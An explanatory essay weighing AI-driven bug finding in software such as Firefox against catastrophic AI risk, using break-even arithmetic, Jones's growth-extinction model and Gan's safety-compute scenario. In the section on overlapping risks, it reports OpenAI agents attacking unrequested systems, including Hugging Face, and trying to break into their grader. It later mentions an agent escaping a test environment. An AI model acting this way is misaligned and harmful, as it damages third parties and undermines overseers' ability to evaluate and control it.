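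The Chinese company Z.ai has used the same reasoning to defend releasing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained to find vulnerabilities. The company argued that the world needs an "open shield" because attackers can already reach so much software (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*).

Others think the danger outweighs any such benefit. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving fast through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks slowing down is not enough: "You need to stop the car!" (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Someone can welcome every security fix in Firefox and still agree with him, because the fixes are not evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

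The argument from bug fixing to continued development has four premises:

1. The benefit is real after subtracting its costs.
2. Getting the benefit requires more capable models, not just wider use of existing ones.
3. If development slowed, defenders would lose the benefit or attackers would gain the advantage.
4. The benefit is large compared with the risks of continuing.

If the premise about new models fails, the premise about attackers could partly make up for it. Even if existing models can find today's bugs, defenders might need newer models to keep up with attackers who have them.

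### Whether the benefit is real after costs

Firefox and Chrome users very likely benefited, because the browsers' developers fixed hundreds of serious bugs and the updates reach most users automatically. There were also drawbacks, including overwork at curl, engineering time taken from other parts of Firefox, and the break-ins that followed PHP's emergency release.

The balance is less clear for smaller projects. Velasco points out in *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that many of them lack Mozilla's resources. A project that receives 50 correct reports and fixes five has gained something, but it also has 45 known flaws that it didn't have to worry about before.

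The benefit also depends on who uses the models. According to Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, companies that maintain software almost always want to fix its flaws, while criminals want to exploit them. Governments do both, and a government that finds a vulnerability with AI may keep it secret for its own use, in which case the discovery makes nobody's software safer.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many attacks the fixes made in 2026 prevented, and the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited did not fall. The overall benefit is probably positive, but its size is unknown.

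### Whether defenders need more capable models

The best evidence that new models matter comes from Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it and Mythos Preview found 271, although better tools and a wider search explain part of the increase.

AISLE, a company that sells a bug-finding system, disputes that defenders need the strongest models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company gave small, cheap models the relevant code from vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that gives a stranger full control of some computers. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder to find. One small model identified the whole chain of mistakes, while another reported that the code was sound.

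But a model that called everything vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test. After AISLE published its results, a reader found that one of the small models still reported the flaw in the patched code. AISLE then gave the patched function to six models three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 attempts, and only one model was right all three times.

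Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 50 of which contain a vulnerability. A model that finds all 50 but also flags 10% of the safe functions will produce about 10,000 false alarms, or 200 for every real vulnerability. A harness that runs test cases could remove most of these false alarms, and Fort argues that such a system matters more than the model inside it.

Fort also acknowledges that the test did not show small models searching a whole codebase. According to a forum post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, people often cited the result as if it had. Semgrep ran a test closer to a real search, using one vulnerability that Mythos Preview had discovered. None of the models it tested found the flaw when they had to search the whole file, and none found it reliably even when given only the function that contained it. They found it reliably only when the instructions described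 how the flaw worked.

AISLE's record on real software is a better argument. By AISLE's own count of public credits, it and Anthropic each had three CVEs in the same FreeBSD release cycle. Fort says AISLE used a range of models, and that Anthropic's did not consistently do better than the others.

Any one model's lead can also be short. On 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

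GPT-5.5 was a new model, so this doesn't show that the models of 2024 would have been enough, and Mozilla's failed experiments with GPT-4 suggest they were not. Most likely, AI had to reach roughly the level of early 2026 before searches like Mozilla's could work, and several models have now reached it. If so, defenders could keep finding large numbers of bugs for years with the models they already have, and Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed candidate bugs would give them work even without new searches.

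Better models might help more with writing patches. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the best agent failed about four in ten tasks, and a much larger budget barely helped. This room for improvement is the strongest reason to think defenders would gain from further development, although the newest models may already do better than those tested.

More capable models could also help attackers more than defenders. Fort thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building complicated attacks, and that defenders need to do this much less often than they need to find, check and fix bugs. Defenders do sometimes need a working attack, such as the one that persuaded PHP's developers to act on an old warning.

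### Whether slowing down would help attackers

In December 2026, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued against slowing research. Anthropic had just published results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. AI companies had also privately told the US government about weaknesses in some encryption already in use. US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer methods for national security systems.

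*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing such discoveries, since people need time to protect their systems, but distinguishes this from slowing the discoveries themselves. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so holding back legitimate researchers would not stop their adversaries. She also argues that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

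The progress of open-weight models supports her point about containment. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company delayed releasing its weights by only two weeks. A software developer who writes as jyn estimates that Z.ai's models have usually been three to six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the American companies stopped and Z.ai did not, attackers could soon have tools as good as the defenders' best.

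Jyn also argues that a blanket ban on using the strongest models would make things worse, because defenders would lose their best tool when they most need it. That is a good argument against banning existing models, but not against limiting the training of more capable ones, since defenders could keep using the models they have.

The effect of slowing down depends on who slows down:

| Who stops building more capable models | Likely effect on software security |
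|---|---|
| One company | Rivals continue, and defenders can switch to their models |
| All companies in one country | Foreign developers catch up, and attackers may get stronger tools than defenders |
| All leading developers worldwide | Attackers' models stop improving too, and defenders can work through known bugs |

Goldwasser's objection is strong if one company or country acts alone, but much weaker if all the leading developers accept the same limits. Getting them to agree and checking that they comply is difficult.

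Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his view of how far coordination could go during 2026. In January, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that Anthropic first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on shared limits, and that governments try to coordinate with China. He described this as a plan to move at a safer pace, not to halt.

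A partial agreement might hold for some time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By that estimate, the leading country could slow down for several months and stay ahead, but not indefinitely.

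Restricting access also has drawbacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models away from bad actors could take money and attention from patching, and could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. This supports spending more on repairs whatever happens to AI development. For example, owners of PHP servers were slow to install a patch, and a stronger model would not have installed it for them.

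### Security risks and other catastrophic risks

The benefit of fixing bugs is easiest to compare with the risk of more cyberattacks, because both affect the same software. So far, public records of attacks don't show a disaster.

Such comparisons can't show whether people will lose control of AI systems, which would happen if a system pursued goals its developers didn't intend and they could no longer stop it. The number of bugs a model finds is evidence of its skill, but a skilled model can be safe or dangerous. The comparisons also can't show whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, which fixing bugs in Firefox does nothing to prevent. In June, Amodei wrote that the cyber risks of models like Mythos Preview were only the first, that biological risks could soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

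The two kinds of risk do overlap in one case. Amodei describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also tried to break into the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

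A botnet spreads by exploiting vulnerabilities, so fixing them in advance would make it harder for the botnet to spread. Better bug finding could reduce the harm from agents that escape control by hacking. But the same ability makes those agents more dangerous, and whether the benefit outweighs the danger depends on whether users install the fixes before the agents exploit the bugs. The prediction of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's judgement, and any rules based on it would affect his company.

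### The break-even rule

A simple rule makes it possible to compare a benefit with an uncertain loss. If continued development brings a benefit *B* but adds a probability *p* of a loss *L*, it is worthwhile only if

*B* > *p* × *L*

Dividing *B* by *L* gives the highest acceptable probability. Both *B* and *p* must measure the difference between continuing AI development and slowing it down, so *B* excludes bugs that existing models would have found anyway, and *p* excludes dangers that existing models already pose.

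In the invented example below, better bug finding from one more year of rapid AI development is worth $80 billion. The two possible losses are a severe attack across the internet and the death of all 8 billion people alive, with each life valued at $1 million. US government agencies normally use a much higher value per life when they weigh the cost of safety rules.

| Possible loss | Size of loss | Highest acceptable added probability |
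|---|---|---|
| Severe internet-wide attack | $800 billion | 10% |
| Death of everyone alive | $8,000 trillion | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The same benefit can justify a substantial risk of a bad cyberattack but almost no risk of human extinction. If several harms are possible, the expected harms add up, so a benefit that exceeds each one may still be smaller than the total.

Better software is only one of AI's benefits. If medicine, science and cheaper goods brought the total benefit to $8 trillion for the year, the highest acceptable probability of extinction would rise a hundredfold to 0.1%. The case for continued development therefore depends on benefits beyond bug fixing, unless the added risk of extinction is extremely small.

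The rule also treats every dollar as equally valuable, but a family whose income rises from $20,000 a year to $40,000 gains far more well-being than one whose income rises from $1 million to $1,020,000. When the benefit is a much richer world, accounting for this difference can completely change the answer.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones examined this problem in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simplest version, society can use AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. Each year of use makes people richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. Once society stops, income no longer grows and the risk ends.

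Jones's main example has AI raising consumption, the amount people spend on goods and services, by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction. To compare the two, the model uses *v*, the value of a year of life divided by the value of a year's consumption. For the United States today, Jones takes *v* to be about 6. If *g* is the yearly growth and *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, another year of AI is worthwhile only while

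*g* > *δ* × *v*

At the start, the gain is 10% and the cost is 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should use AI. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and get less from each extra purchase. Society should stop using AI when *v* reaches 10, since the cost then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma (*γ*). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount of well-being.

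Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. When *γ* = 1, *v* = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. When *γ* = 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57. The table gives these results and a similar calculation for *γ* = 3.

| *γ* | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
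| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The growth and the yearly risk are the same in every row. Raising only *γ* from 1 to 2 changes the result from society accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to society stopping after less than five years. People usually quote the first row, as The Digital Speaker's *AI* does, but many economists think a *γ* of 2 or more fits people's behaviour better.

The answer is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, the initial loss would be 12%, more than the 10% gain, so society should not use AI at all, whatever the value of *γ*.

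Jones also considers medical advances that help people live longer. In that case, society should accept a much larger risk even if *γ* is high, because AI would save lives as well as endanger them. Better software mostly saves money and reduces inconvenience, so it counts as a gain in consumption, which becomes less valuable as people get richer. Some fixes protect lives, for example by preventing attacks on hospitals, but nobody has measured how many.

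As an invented example, assume that AI bug fixing improves software enough to add 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth. In the model, with *v* at 6, this benefit would justify a yearly chance of extinction below about 0.017%, or roughly 1 in 6,000. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher would need a larger benefit than this to justify it.

Jones's numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the tradeoff works. Nobody knows the yearly risk, and the simple model doesn't include making AI safer or pausing and resuming development. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended it to cover pauses. After a correction to the code in August 2025, the new results included cases in which pausing was the best choice.

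### When the risk depends on how AI is built

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risk depends on how companies and governments act. He objects to weighing AI's benefits against a fixed chance of disaster, as if developers were rolling "grim cosmic dice". If he is right, people should compare different ways of continuing AI development with each other, as well as with stopping.

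Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes such a comparison using a model in which an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research into more capable models and research into safety. In a full-speed scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took this figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

Under an alternative plan, the company does safety research first and then repeats the development it would have done anyway. Its computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so if it starts a year late, it can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

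Gan does not convert catastrophe and lost services into the same units, but we can compare them with the break-even rule. The plan gives up 13% of the services to cut the chance of catastrophe by 67 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the harm from the catastrophe would exceed about a fifth of the value of five years of AI services. A permanent loss of human control would do far more harm than that.

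The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would at first be 57 times as dangerous as the safety limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so reaching the limit would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months before a rival catches up, and development must also fit within that time. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

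A delay like this would slow bug fixing modestly. Defenders could keep using existing models while they waited for better ones, and a few months is short compared with the time volunteer projects need to fix the bugs they already know about.

### Where people stood in late 2026

Most of the prominent positions fall between stopping and continuing without limits. OpenAI includes cyber defence among the reasons to build smarter AI, but Altman and Brockman also want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

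Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender human control. They said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. They argued that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. But they did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

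Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 30 November he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also announced it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help improve later ones. Landymore reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its alignment (how well it follows its developers' intentions).

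Critics doubt that Anthropic's actions match its warnings. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, led a public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and published it the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. The signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". They also say that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*).

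The signatories don't agree on what should happen instead. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster development. The statement concerns one company's conduct and leaves open whether AI's benefits exceed its risks.

Those who think delay does more harm than good object to different kinds of delay. Kimball opposes a halt to building data centres, Goldwasser opposes slowing legitimate cryptography research, and jyn opposes taking the strongest models away from defenders. All three could be right, and a coordinated limit on the most capable new models could still be worthwhile.

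Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period far too short. Even if six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and AI that people can't control, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add 84 days in total. In Gan's scenario, the cheapest plan that keeps the danger below the limit needs seven and a half months of safety research before development resumes.
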